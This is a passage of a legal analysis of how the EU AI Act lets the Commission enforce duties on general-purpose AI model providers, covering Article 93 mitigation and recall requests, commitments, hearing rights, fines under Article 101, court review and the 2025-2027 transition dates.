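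Point (a) omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. Commentary on the Act tends not to mention this. artificialintelligenceact.eu describes point (a) as a power to make providers comply with "their obligations", and Lawfare uses almost the same words, but neither discusses the omission. The arguments for each side are therefore inferences from the Act's wording, and no court has considered them.

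A provider would argue that lawmakers deliberately left Article 55 out of point (a). Article 91 names both Articles 53 and 55 when it describes the documents the Commission can demand, so lawmakers mentioned Article 55 where they wanted it to apply. Chapter V also puts Articles 53 and 54 in one section and Article 55 in another, and point (a) follows that division. Most importantly, if point (a) covered Article 55's duty to mitigate systemic risks, the Commission could demand mitigation without testing the model, and the condition in point (b) would have no purpose.

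The Commission could reply with recital 164, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*. Under that recital, compliance with model providers' obligations "should be enforceable, inter alia, through requests to take appropriate measures", with no exception for Article 55. The Commission could also point out that the narrow reading has odd results. If a developer failed to report a serious incident, or kept a model's parameters on a poorly protected server, the Commission would have to carry out an evaluation before it could request any correction under point (b), even though ordinary tests of the model's behaviour would reveal neither failure.

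The provider's reading is probably the better one, because a recital cannot add an article to a list. The Commission therefore apparently cannot use point (a) to tell a provider to start complying with Article 55. This limits the Commission less than it might seem. Article 53 requires providers to document their safety tests, so the Commission can use point (a) to ask for a missing test record. It can also demand details of an incident under Article 91 and fine a breach of Article 55 directly.

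Point (a) also omits the duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk. This omission matters less because the Commission can designate such a model itself.

### Mitigation after an evaluation

Under point (b), a "substantiated" concern has to rest on evidence from an evaluation. The Commission does not have to prove that the model will cause harm or that its provider has broken a rule. The Act does not list the mitigation measures that the Commission can request, but they might include stronger filters or a requirement that a person approve certain actions before the model takes them.

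Point (b) refers to Article 92 as a whole, so an evaluation that began as a compliance check should satisfy it. If testers checking a provider's documentation discover that the model can help people build a biological weapon, the Commission should not have to open a new evaluation.

But a concern from any other source, such as the provider's own alarming test results, a qualified alert or a serious incident, does not meet the condition. The AI Office would first have to consult the Board and evaluate the model. The evaluation might be quick if testers only needed to reproduce a known failure, since the Act sets no minimum length. The condition is still awkward in an emergency, and the procedural regulation later provided interim measures for such cases.

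### When the Commission can restrict or recall a model

Point (c) has no such condition. Read literally, Article 93 requires the Commission to evaluate a model before asking for mitigation measures, such as a better filter, but not before asking the provider to take the model off the market.

The Act is much more specific about AI systems. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that a national authority that finds a system in breach must order its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within fifteen working days at most. If the system complies with the Act, the authority must find a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights before it can order measures. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop anything. Of these, only Article 93(1)(c) applied to general-purpose models, so foreign experience offers little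 help in interpreting it.

Article 93 does not mention serious or extreme cases, but lawyers and officials usually describe point (c) as if it applied only to them. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists restriction, withdrawal and recall as options "in serious cases", and Lawfare describes them as measures for "the most extreme case". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September 2026 that they were possible "in extreme cases and where necessary". These descriptions are reasonable predictions of how the Commission will behave.

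The arguments on both sides are inferences from the text. The Commission could argue that lawmakers must have wanted it to be able to act quickly, since they attached a condition to point (b) but none to point (c). A provider could answer that recital 164 presents restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce compliance, so there must be a breach first. It could add that the condition in point (b) would have little effect if the Commission could avoid it by requesting a harsher measure.

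A court would probably settle somewhere in between. Under the EU's general principle of proportionality, an authority must choose the least onerous measure that achieves its aim. The Commission would therefore have to explain why a fix would not be enough, which would be very hard without evidence of a breach or a serious risk. But it shouldn't always need a formal evaluation. If a provider admitted that criminals were using its model to attack hospitals and that it could not stop them, an evaluation would add little.

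Point (c) may also make up for the omission of Article 55 from point (a). The Commission could ask a provider to restrict a model until it has secured its servers, which would in effect be an order to comply with Article 55. The provider would no doubt object that this circumvents point (a). That objection would be weak if thieves could otherwise steal a dangerous model, but strong if the provider had merely been late with an incident report.

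A restriction can also be much milder than removal. In June 2026, according to Perez, Anthropic released the same model in two forms. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. The Commission could presumably ask for a similar arrangement under point (c), because limiting a model to approved customers restricts its supply.

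### Whether a request binds the provider

Articles 91 and 92 expressly oblige a provider to supply the information or access that the Commission requests. Article 93 does not expressly oblige a provider to take the measures that the Commission requests, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, this obligation can come from the general duty to cooperate in Article 53(3). Article 101 also makes failure to comply with a requested measure a separate ground for a fine.

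A request under Article 93 is in practice an order, and both Perez and Lawfare describe the article as a power to "require" measures. A provider might argue that a request can be declined, and that cooperating with an authority is different from obeying it, but this argument is weak because it would make little sense to fine a company for lawfully declining.

The Commission cannot itself carry out an order under Article 93. If the operator of a non-compliant AI system does not act, the national authority must prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Article 93 gives the Commission no equivalent power over models. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a recall, but it cannot use Article 93 to make a cloud company or an app store stop offering the model.

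### Structured dialogue and commitments

Most problems will probably never lead to a formal request. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since August 2025 and regards them as its "first tool of choice". It may use its formal powers if these talks are not enough.

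Those talks are informal, whereas Article 93(2) provides for a structured dialogue before the Commission requests a measure. The AI Office decides whether to start one, and the provider cannot require it to. The Act sets no agenda or time limit for the dialogue and does not require the AI Office to publish anything about it.

The structured dialogue matters mainly because it lets a provider offer commitments. Under Article 93(3), the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to take steps that reduce a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission may then make these commitments binding by decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". It can also refuse the offer and request its own measures.

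If the weakness in the hypothetical Dutch travel assistant affected thousands of products, the model's developer might offer to add a filter, test every update before release and send the results to the AI Office. If the Commission accepted, the developer would have to do all this, but the case would end without a finding that it had broken the law.

Lawfare likens this to the commitments procedure in EU competition law. It benefits the Commission as well as the provider. The Commission gets mitigation without the evaluation that point (b) requires, and a developer usually knows better than an outsider which fix will work.

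The disadvantage is that people outside the talks may not learn how dangerous the model was. Before making commitments binding in competition cases, the Commission must publish a summary of them and invite comments. Article 93 does not require this, so independent researchers may have no chance to point out that a filter is easy to bypass. Lawfare warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office is reluctant to confront them.

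Commitments under Article 93(3) can only address systemic risks, so a provider without a copyright policy cannot end its case by offering them. The Commission might well drop the case, though, once the provider adopted a policy.

The 2024 text does not specify what happens if a provider breaks a binding commitment, whereas competition law expressly allows a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments into account when it sets the amount of a fine, but does not list breaking them as a ground for one. The Commission would probably have to rely on the untested argument that the provider had breached its general duty to cooperate. Even after declaring that there are no further grounds for action, the Commission can reopen closed fining proceedings under the procedural regulation if the provider breaks its commitments, if the decision to close relied on misleading information,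 or if the systemic risks change significantly.

### The right to be heard

Article 94 gives model providers the rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, with any necessary adjustments. These rights, set out in *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), apply to "any measure, decision or order", which almost certainly includes a request that the Commission can enforce with a fine.

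The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure, notify the provider without delay, and explain how and by when the provider can challenge it. The provider normally has at least ten working days to be heard before the measure is taken. If the measure is too urgent to allow a prior hearing, for reasons such as health or safety, the Commission must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

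Ten working days is short for a dispute about a complex model, but Anthropic had far less time under American law in June 2026. The US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. The company contested the order and called for a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

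Article 94 protects only the model's provider. A company whose whole business is built on the model has no right to a hearing under that article, even though a recall could force it to close.

### What withdrawal and recall mean for a model

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems. In AGORA's copy of the 2024 text, withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting the system back from deployers (the organisations that use it), taking it out of service or disabling its use. The definitions of "placing on the market" and "making available on the market" mention general-purpose models, so the Commission's power to restrict the supply of these models has a clearer basis than its power to recall them.

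Article 93 expressly provides for recalling a model, so a provider could hardly argue that the term means nothing. A court would have to borrow one of two definitions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the market surveillance regulation, defines recall as only the return of a product from its end user. That works for physical products but not for software, since a customer can send back a file and keep a copy. The AI Act's definition for systems fits better because it includes disabling. On that reading, withdrawal stops new supply, and recall also ends use by those who already have the model.

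This reading has not been confirmed, and Perez reads Article 93(1)(c) more narrowly, as a power over market availability and not over a system in operation. The difference matters a great deal when customers have their own copies of a model, but little when the model runs only on its provider's servers.

### Models on the provider's own servers

A recall is easiest when customers use the model over the internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for different levels of access to AI, lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts, including revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model. Withdrawal and recall have much the same effect in this case because no customer has a copy.

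The main difficulty is limiting a restriction to the EU market, where the Commission's power applies. In June 2026, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Sorting customers by country is easier because a provider can use billing addresses and network locations, but some people would get around the block with a virtual private network.

Anthropic restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the known way around its safeguards. Perez observes that laws on stopping AI contain almost nothing about restarting it. The same is true of Article 93, so the Commission would have to decide what evidence of a fix it needed. It would be sensible to specify this in the original request.

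### Models inside other companies' products

A recall would immediately disable any product that calls the model on the provider's servers, such as a travel assistant, unless the product's maker had another model ready. Switching takes time because the maker has to test the product again. Unless the danger is acute, the Commission could first stop sales to new customers and give existing ones a few months to switch, which would also be easier to defend as proportionate.

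Some customers instead run a licensed copy on their own computers. The provider can disable those copies only if it has built in a technical lock, and can require customers to delete them only if its contracts say so. The Commission cannot use Article 93 against the customers, because they are not the model's providers. National authorities may have to act against each product separately, and would need grounds for action against the system itself, not just the model inside it.

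### Models that people have downloaded

A recall is least effective against an open model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* explains that once someone has downloaded a model's weights (its parameters), the developer loses all control over that copy. The new holder can remove the safeguards, train the model for another purpose and pass it on without the developer knowing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that there is no way to roll back all existing copies. It adds that developers cannot guarantee that users will install an update. A request for mitigation under point (b) therefore has the same weakness.

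The provider can still delete its own download page, ask other sites to remove their copies and warn users. These steps would slow the model's spread, and some businesses would stop using it. But sites that host models have no duty to obey a request addressed to the provider. Perez found that none of the forty instruments was aimed at such sites.

The provider would probably not face a fine merely because copies survived. The Act defines a recall, for AI systems, as a measure "aiming to achieve" their return or disabling, so a provider that has done everything it can should have complied. The Commission can also impose fines only for intentional or negligent conduct.

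For open models, the most important decision therefore comes before release. Providers that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice promise not to release a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, and to restrict, withdraw or recall it if necessary. But as Perez notes, the signatory decides whether the risks are acceptable. If it decides wrongly and publishes the weights, Article 93 gives the Commission no way to undo the release.

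## The 2024 text: fines and review by the courts

The Commission cannot itself switch off a model, so its other powers depend largely on the threat of a fine under Article 101. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the power to fine is "free-standing", which means the Commission can fine a provider without first testing its model or asking for a fix. The Commission "may" impose a fine, so it can choose not to even when it has proved an infringement.

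### The four grounds

Article 101(1), in the European Commission's copy of the Act, allows a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently:

- infringed "the relevant provisions" of the Act (point (a));
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information (point (b));
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 (point (c));
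- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92 (point (d)).

All four grounds have the same maximum fine, so a provider can be fined as much for a misleading answer as for failing to secure a dangerous model. Article 99, which appears with its latest changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that mislead national authorities about AI systems. The stricter rule for models is reasonable, since the Commission depends heavily on what providers tell it.

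Point (b) leaves open whether a provider can be fined for false information that it volunteers, for instance in an informal dialogue. The words about misleading information do not mention Article 91 again, so the Commission could argue that they cover any statement. A provider would answer that all of point (b) concerns replies to formal requests, which must warn of fines. The provider's reading seems more natural, and it gives the AI Office a good reason to put its most important questions in a formal request.

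### How far "the relevant provisions" reach

Point (a) plainly covers Articles 53 and 55. On artificialintelligenceact.eu's broad reading, it also covers notification (Article 52), cooperation (Article 53(3)) and the appointment of an authorised representative (Article 54). The preamble supports this reading. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* states that fines should help enforce "the obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models", and it does not distinguish safety duties from procedural ones.

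There are two reasonable arguments for a narrower reading. First, the EU courts require a clear legal basis for any penalty, and Article 101 has only the vague word "relevant", whereas Article 99 lists each provision whose breach can lead to a fine. Second, if point (a) covered every failure to cooperate, points (b) to (d) would be almost redundant, because a provider that withholds documents or access is not cooperating.

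These arguments are much stronger against Article 53(3) than against Articles 52 and 54. Notifying the Commission and appointing a representative are specific duties, and no other ground covers them. If they fell outside point (a), a developer could conceal a very large training run from the Commission without risking a fine for doing so. A fine based only on a general lack of cooperation would be easier to challenge.

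The word "relevant" presumably excludes a company's duties as the provider of an AI system. For example, OpenAI has transparency duties under Article 50 because it provides ChatGPT, but Article 99 already covers breaches of those. The Commission also cannot fine a signatory of the code of practice just for breaking a promise in it, since the code is not part of the Act. It would have to show that the signatory had breached a duty in the Act itself, such as the duty to mitigate systemic risks.

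### Intention or negligence

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled a €746 million data protection fine against Amazon on 12 March 2026, although it confirmed that Amazon had broken the rules. The national regulator had imposed the fine without first establishing intent or negligence, which the Court of Justice made a condition for such fines in *Deutsche Wohnen*. It had also failed to look at all the other corrective measures open to it, so the judges sent the case back.

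The Commission is unlikely to make the same mistake, because Article 101 expressly requires fault. This standard may not be very demanding. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it realised this. A regulator does not have to prove that management knew. The Court would probably apply a similar test to model providers.

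Fault is easiest to prove when a provider ignores a formal request, because the request states the deadline and the possible fine. It is harder to prove for the safety duties, because a model can behave in ways its developer did not foresee, and the duty to use state-of-the-art tests is unclear where the state of the art is unclear. If competent testers would have missed a problem, the developer was probably not negligent. In the hypothetical case of the Dutch travel assistant, though, the developer seems negligent because it never tested its update, and a simple test with a thousand emails would have revealed the weakness.

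A provider could also defend itself by showing that it followed the Commission's guidelines. Even if the Court later rejected those guidelines, the Commission could hardly call the provider negligent for relying on them.

### Calculating the maximum

If T is the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, the largest possible fine is

max(0.03 × T, €15 million)

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, since 3% of that is €15 million. Below that turnover, the maximum stays at €15 million, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller providers.

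| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €0.3 million | €15 million | 150% |
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million | 5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

Turnover here means the provider's worldwide revenue, including revenue from products unrelated to AI, regardless of profit. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, so the Commission could fine the company up to about $392 million. Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company spent $34 billion that year, so the maximum fine would be a little over 1% of its spending.

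The "preceding financial year" is probably the year before the Commission's decision, as in competition law, not the year before the infringement. The difference is large for companies that grow as quickly as AI developers. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), so a fine imposed in December 2026 could not exceed about $138 million. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. The maximum for a fine imposed in January 2027 would therefore be at least $489 million, and about $980 million if revenue in the second half only matched the first.

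It is unclear whether the 3% cap applies to each infringement or to all the infringements in one decision combined. If the developer in the Dutch case supplied false documentation, skipped a required test and then misled the Commission about it, the Commission might argue that each was a separate infringement with its own cap. The developer would reply that Article 101 refers to "fines" in the plural, so one cap covers them all. The Commission would have a stronger case for treating the misleading answer separately, because it is a different act, at a different time, under a different ground for fines.

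### Whose turnover counts in a group

Suppose a subsidiary with a turnover of €1 billion provides a model, and its whole corporate group has a turnover of €200 billion. The maximum fine is €30 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counts, but €6 billion if the group's does.

The wording favours the lower figure. Article 101 refers to providers and "their" turnover, and the European Commission describes a provider as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", which suggests a single entity. Article 99 instead bases its percentages on the turnover of an "undertaking", which in EU competition law means a whole economic unit and can include a parent company and its subsidiaries. The Court of Justice used this meaning to calculate the maximum fine under data protection law in *Deutsche Wohnen*, but that law also uses the word "undertaking", so the judgment does not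 settle the question for Article 101.

The European Commission could argue that Article 101 requires fines to be dissuasive. A €30 million limit would hardly dissuade a €200 billion group, and any group could reduce its potential fine by moving its models into a subsidiary with little revenue. This is a good policy argument, but lawmakers chose the word "undertaking" in Article 99 and left it out of Article 101. The Commission's procedural regulation does not define turnover either.

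The dispute may matter less in practice. If a parent has a subsidiary develop a model and then places it on the market under the parent's name, the parent is the provider, and its turnover would count even on a literal reading. To get the lower limit, a group would have to let the subsidiary market the model under the subsidiary's name, which few well-known companies would like to do.

### No lower limit for small firms

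Under Article 99(6), small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, face the lower of the two limits. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 added a similar rule for somewhat larger companies (small mid-caps). Neither rule applies to model providers. In the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, paragraph 6 covers fines "referred to in this Article", meaning Article 99, and the new paragraph 6a covers only fines under Article 99(4) and (5). Article 101 still refers to whichever limit is higher.

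A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore face a fine of up to €15 million over its model. For an ordinary breach of the rules on high-risk systems, its maximum fine would be 3% of turnover, or €300,000. A public research institute that released a model commercially would also face the €15 million limit, even if it had almost no revenue.

This is a maximum, and the Commission must keep every fine proportionate, so it could not reasonably bankrupt a start-up for publishing a summary of its training data late. But Article 99 also requires member states to consider the economic viability of small firms, and Article 101 has no such requirement. The difference is odd given how much France and Germany worried during the negotiations about the burden on their AI companies.

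### Fixing the amount

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as "proportionality and appropriateness". Article 99 gives national authorities a much longer list of factors, including the number of people affected, any profit from the infringement, the degree of cooperation, and whether the company reported the problem itself. The Commission can probably consider most of these as part of appropriateness, but a provider that reports its own infringement early has no guarantee of a lower fine.

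National authorities must also consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct, but Article 101 does not require this of the Commission. A developer that trained a model on personal data without a legal basis and then concealed this in its technical documentation might face a data protection fine as well as one from the Commission. General EU law limits double punishment, but it does not prevent two authorities from penalising different offences.

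When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account commitments made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify how much weight to give them, or that they should lower the fine. That is presumably the aim, since companies would otherwise have less reason to sign the code. The article refers to commitments that a provider has "made" and does not require that the provider kept them. Even so, if a signatory promised to test every update and then did not, the Commission could reasonably refuse any reduction. It might even treat the promise as evidence of fault, because the signatory clearly knew that the tests mattered.

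### The missing periodic penalty

Under the same paragraph of Article 101, the factors apply when the Commission fixes the amount of "the fine or periodic penalty payment". A periodic penalty payment is a sum that keeps growing, usually by the day, until a company complies. The article does not mention such payments anywhere else, so it does not specify whether the Commission may impose them, what would trigger them or how high they could be.

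The European Commission's procedural regulation adds to the confusion. Its rules on limitation periods refer several times to periodic penalty payments but give no rate or procedure for imposing them, and its preamble describes Article 101 only as a power to "fine" providers.

The Act's criteria for using periodic penalties give the Commission only a weak argument that lawmakers must have meant to let it impose them. Where EU law allows periodic penalties, it normally does so expressly and sets a maximum rate. Without a maximum, the Commission could in theory charge a provider more in a few months than the 3% limit allows for the original infringement. The Commission also cannot create this power through its own procedural regulation, because an implementing act cannot add a penalty that the Act does not contain.

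The phrase is more likely a leftover from an earlier draft or another law. The article has other signs of hasty editing, such as a missing verb in the sentence about commitments ("shall also into account"). Lawmakers amended Article 99 in July 2026 but did not correct these mistakes. Until they correct the text or a court rules on it, it is safest to assume that the Commission cannot impose periodic penalties on model providers.

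### A provider that keeps refusing

If OpenAI refused to give the Commission access to a model, the Commission could impose a single fine of up to $392 million, based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue. A longer refusal would justify a larger fine within that limit. Once the Commission had imposed the maximum, further days of refusal would not add to the fine until the Commission's next decision.

The Commission could then make a new request with a new deadline and impose another fine if OpenAI refused again. This should not count as punishing the company twice for the same conduct, because the second refusal would be a new one. But each fine requires new preliminary findings and another hearing. If the Commission managed to fine the company once a year, refusing would cost it at most 3% of its turnover annually, which a developer with something serious to hide might accept.

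The Commission could also threaten the provider's access to the EU market. Refusing an evaluation would prevent the Commission from requesting mitigation, but apparently not from requesting withdrawal, which needs no prior evaluation. The Commission could argue that a model nobody can check should not stay on the market. A court would probably accept this more readily for a model with systemic risk than for a small one. If the provider ignored the withdrawal request too, the Commission could only fine it again.

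Collecting the fines may also be difficult. Under the EU treaties, national authorities enforce the Commission's fines through each member state's ordinary civil procedure. This works much less well against a developer whose assets are all in the United States or China than against one with bank accounts or offices in Europe, because courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties.

### Challenging a fine

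A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The General Court, the lower of the CJEU's two courts, hears such cases first. Article 101(5) gives the CJEU "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them.

In an ordinary case, EU judges can only annul a decision and leave the Commission to make a new one. When they review a fine, they can also change the amount themselves. If the Commission fined a provider €300 million for three infringements but proved only two, the judges could reduce the fine to €200 million without sending the case back. They could also raise the fine if they thought it too low. They have very rarely done so in competition cases, but a provider with a weak case has to consider the possibility.

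### Challenging other decisions

Every Commission decision under the Act is open to review, according to recital 169 (Mishcon de Reya's copy). A provider therefore does not have to wait for a fine before asking the General Court to annul a binding demand for access, a designation as a model with systemic risk or a recall. It normally has two months from notification to apply, plus ten days to allow for distance. It must show that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. It cannot challenge preliminary findings on their own, because they do not yet change its legal position.

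EU judges usually leave complex technical assessments to the Commission unless it has made a manifest error. They decide questions of law themselves, such as what the omission of Article 55 from Article 93(1)(a) means and whether a recall requires a breach. A provider would therefore find it easier to argue that the Commission used the wrong article than that the Commission's testers misjudged how well a model can write malware.

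Companies other than the provider would find it harder to challenge a decision in court. A firm whose product depends on a recalled model would have to show that the decision concerned it directly and individually, which is difficult if thousands of firms are in the same position. It could more easily intervene in support of the provider's case.

### Whether a challenge suspends payment

Challenging a fine or any other decision in court does not automatically suspend it. Under the treaties, the provider must ask the court for a suspension and show that it has a plausible case, that the matter is urgent, and that its interests outweigh the public interest in immediate effect. The European Commission's procedural regulation likewise refers to suspension of enforcement only by a court, although the Commission can also allow a company time to pay. In competition cases, the Commission usually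 accepts a bank guarantee instead of payment during the litigation.

A large developer would rarely get a fine suspended while challenging it in court, because the Commission can repay the money with interest if the developer wins. Such a challenge can take more than a decade. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel in May 2009, and the two sides were still in court over that decision in 2024.

Suspension matters more when the Commission orders a provider to withdraw a model. Customers who switch to a competitor may never return, and the model can become obsolete before the court rules, so the provider has a better claim that the harm is irreversible. The Commission would answer that leaving a dangerous model on the market could also do irreversible harm, and the judge would have to weigh these risks before the court had fully examined the evidence.

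## August 2025 to July 2026: duties in force, no power to punish

From 2 August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models had to meet their duties under the AI Act, but for the next twelve months the Commission could not fine them for violations, compel them to answer questions, or force them to open a model to testing. The lack of these powers mattered most in the spring of 2026, when European officials wanted to examine a new Anthropic model but could only request access.

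### The calendar

Article 113 sets the dates. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the general starting date is 2 August 2026, with some exceptions. One exception brings Chapter V, which contains the model providers' duties, forward to 2 August 2025. It also brings forward the chapter on penalties, but "with the exception of Article 101", which covers fines for model providers. Articles 88 to 94 are in Chapter IX, which the exception does not mention, so they started on 2 August 2026.

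Articles 88 to 94 include the rules on downstream providers' complaints and the scientific panel's qualified alerts, so neither could be used in the first year. National authorities could not act instead, because the Act's market surveillance rules are also in Chapter IX.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission could designate a model as one with systemic risk from August 2025, and accept or reject a provider's arguments against that classification, because Article 52 is in Chapter V, which applied from that date. Article 53 also required providers to keep a technical file for the AI Office and supply it on request. A provider that refused would have broken the law but faced no penalty.

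Recital 179 of the Act gives the rapid pace of development as the reason for starting the duties early, but does not explain why the powers came later. artificialintelligenceact.eu calls the year an "adjustment period" for providers, but the Commission probably needed the time just as much. The code of practice was due by 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. The Commission adopted the procedural rules for evaluations and fines only in July 2026.

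Under Article 111(3), providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must "take the necessary steps" to comply by 2 August 2027. This deadline applies whether or not they change the model. By contrast, Article 111(2) leaves most older high-risk AI *systems* outside the Act until someone significantly changes their design.

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not change these dates. The rules on models in Articles 111(3) and 113 have the same wording as in 2024, and Wilson Sonsini also concludes that the Omnibus did not affect the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and it added a paragraph to Article 111 giving some providers until December 2026 to mark AI-generated content.

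### Three cases

A developer that first offered a model in the EU in May 2024 has until August 2027 to write the technical file, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If it retires the model before then, it will probably never have to do any of this for that model. Developers replace their models quickly, so they may well retire most of the models covered by the grace period before it ends.

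A model released in October 2025 has no grace period. Its provider needed the technical documentation, the copyright policy and the summary of training content on the day of release. If training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the provider also had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it would. For about ten months, the provider could ignore these duties without risking a fine. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand the documentation and act on what it finds.

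The third case is a March 2026 update of the May 2024 model. The duties applied as soon as the update was released if it is a new model, but will not apply until 2027 if it is only a new version of the old one. The Act does not define "new model", so for now the answer depends on the Commission's guidelines.

| Model | Duties apply from | Fines possible from |
|---|---|---|
| Released in May 2024 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
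| Released in October 2025 | October 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| The 2024 model, trained further by its own developer in 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| A model pre-trained from scratch and released in March 2026, even under the 2024 model's name | March 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

It is less clear whether the Commission can investigate an old model before August 2027. Article 111(3) gives providers time to comply with "the obligations laid down in this Regulation", which seems to include the obligations to answer questions under Article 91 and grant access under Article 92. The Commission could reply that Article 92 lets it investigate a systemic risk without suspecting a breach, and that an old model can be as dangerous as a new one. That is a sensible policy, but the Commission could hardly fine a provider for waiting until 2027 if the provider had a legal right to do so.

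### When an update is a new model

The Commission changed its position on this question between its consultation and the final guidelines. Under the April 2025 draft, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a developer would have created a new model if it modified its own model using more than a third of the original training computation, or if it carried out another large pre-training run. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a large amount of data.

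The final version, published on 18 July 2025, keeps only the second test for the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two texts, interprets this to mean that later development of the same pre-trained model is "never a new model". The one-third threshold now applies only to other companies that modify the model. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) concludes that the final text supports an argument that an updated old model keeps its grace period, but that the guidelines do not clearly resolve the matter.

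Suppose the 2024 model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and its developer uses another 3 × 10^24, or 37.5% of the original, to train it further in 2026. Under the draft, the result would have been a new model with immediate duties. Under the final guidelines, it is still the old model, and its developer has until August 2027 to comply. If a different company did the same training, it would pass the one-third threshold and have duties at once, though only for its modification.

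The update also takes the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold for systemic risk. On a literal reading of Article 111(3), the developer could still wait until 2027 before testing the model for those risks or reporting serious incidents. The Commission might argue that a model that crossed the threshold only in 2026 should not benefit from a rule meant for older models, but neither article contains such an exception.

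The simpler rule lets an old model become far more capable without losing its grace period, because developers now get much of a model's ability from training after pre-training. There is still a case for it, because developers update their models constantly and adding up the computation of each small change would be tedious. The Commission also treats everything after the large pre-training run as part of one lifecycle, which makes the provider of a recent model responsible for its updates too.

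It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a model is exempt. A developer can give an updated model a new name, or a newly trained model an old one, and only its own records will show whether the model is new. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to document why they consider a model exempt. The AI Office may have to request those records before it knows whether it has a case.

A court could reject the Commission's test, since the guidelines bind only the Commission. A strict judge might well find it strange to count a model that has improved this much as one that was on the market in 2024.

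### What providers must do about old training data

Some old models will be difficult to bring into compliance even by 2027. A developer may have trained one on works whose owners had opted out, or may no longer know exactly what was in the data. To remove material from a finished model, a developer has to retrain it or use "unlearning", a set of imperfect techniques for making a model lose specific information.

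Under the guidelines, providers of old models need not retrain or unlearn where this is impossible for past actions or where some information about the training data is unavailable, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. Mayer Brown (2025) adds cases where retrieving the data would cause a "disproportionate burden". Orrick and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) both note that the provider must disclose and justify the gaps.

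This concession is reasonable, because some developers would otherwise have to scrap their models. But usually only the provider knows how hard it would be to recover the data, and a developer that kept poor records has an easier excuse than one that kept good ones. The Commission will have to test these claims in 2027. Because the guidelines interpret only the AI Act, a publisher can still sue under copyright law over the same training data.

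### A year of cooperation

The Commission told providers that the AI Office would take a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach". It wanted providers, especially developers of the most capable models, to make informal contact during training, and it expected those developers to report on their safety measures without being asked. Developers that had trained such a model by 2 August 2025, or were training or planning one for later release, had to notify the Commission within two weeks, by 16 August.

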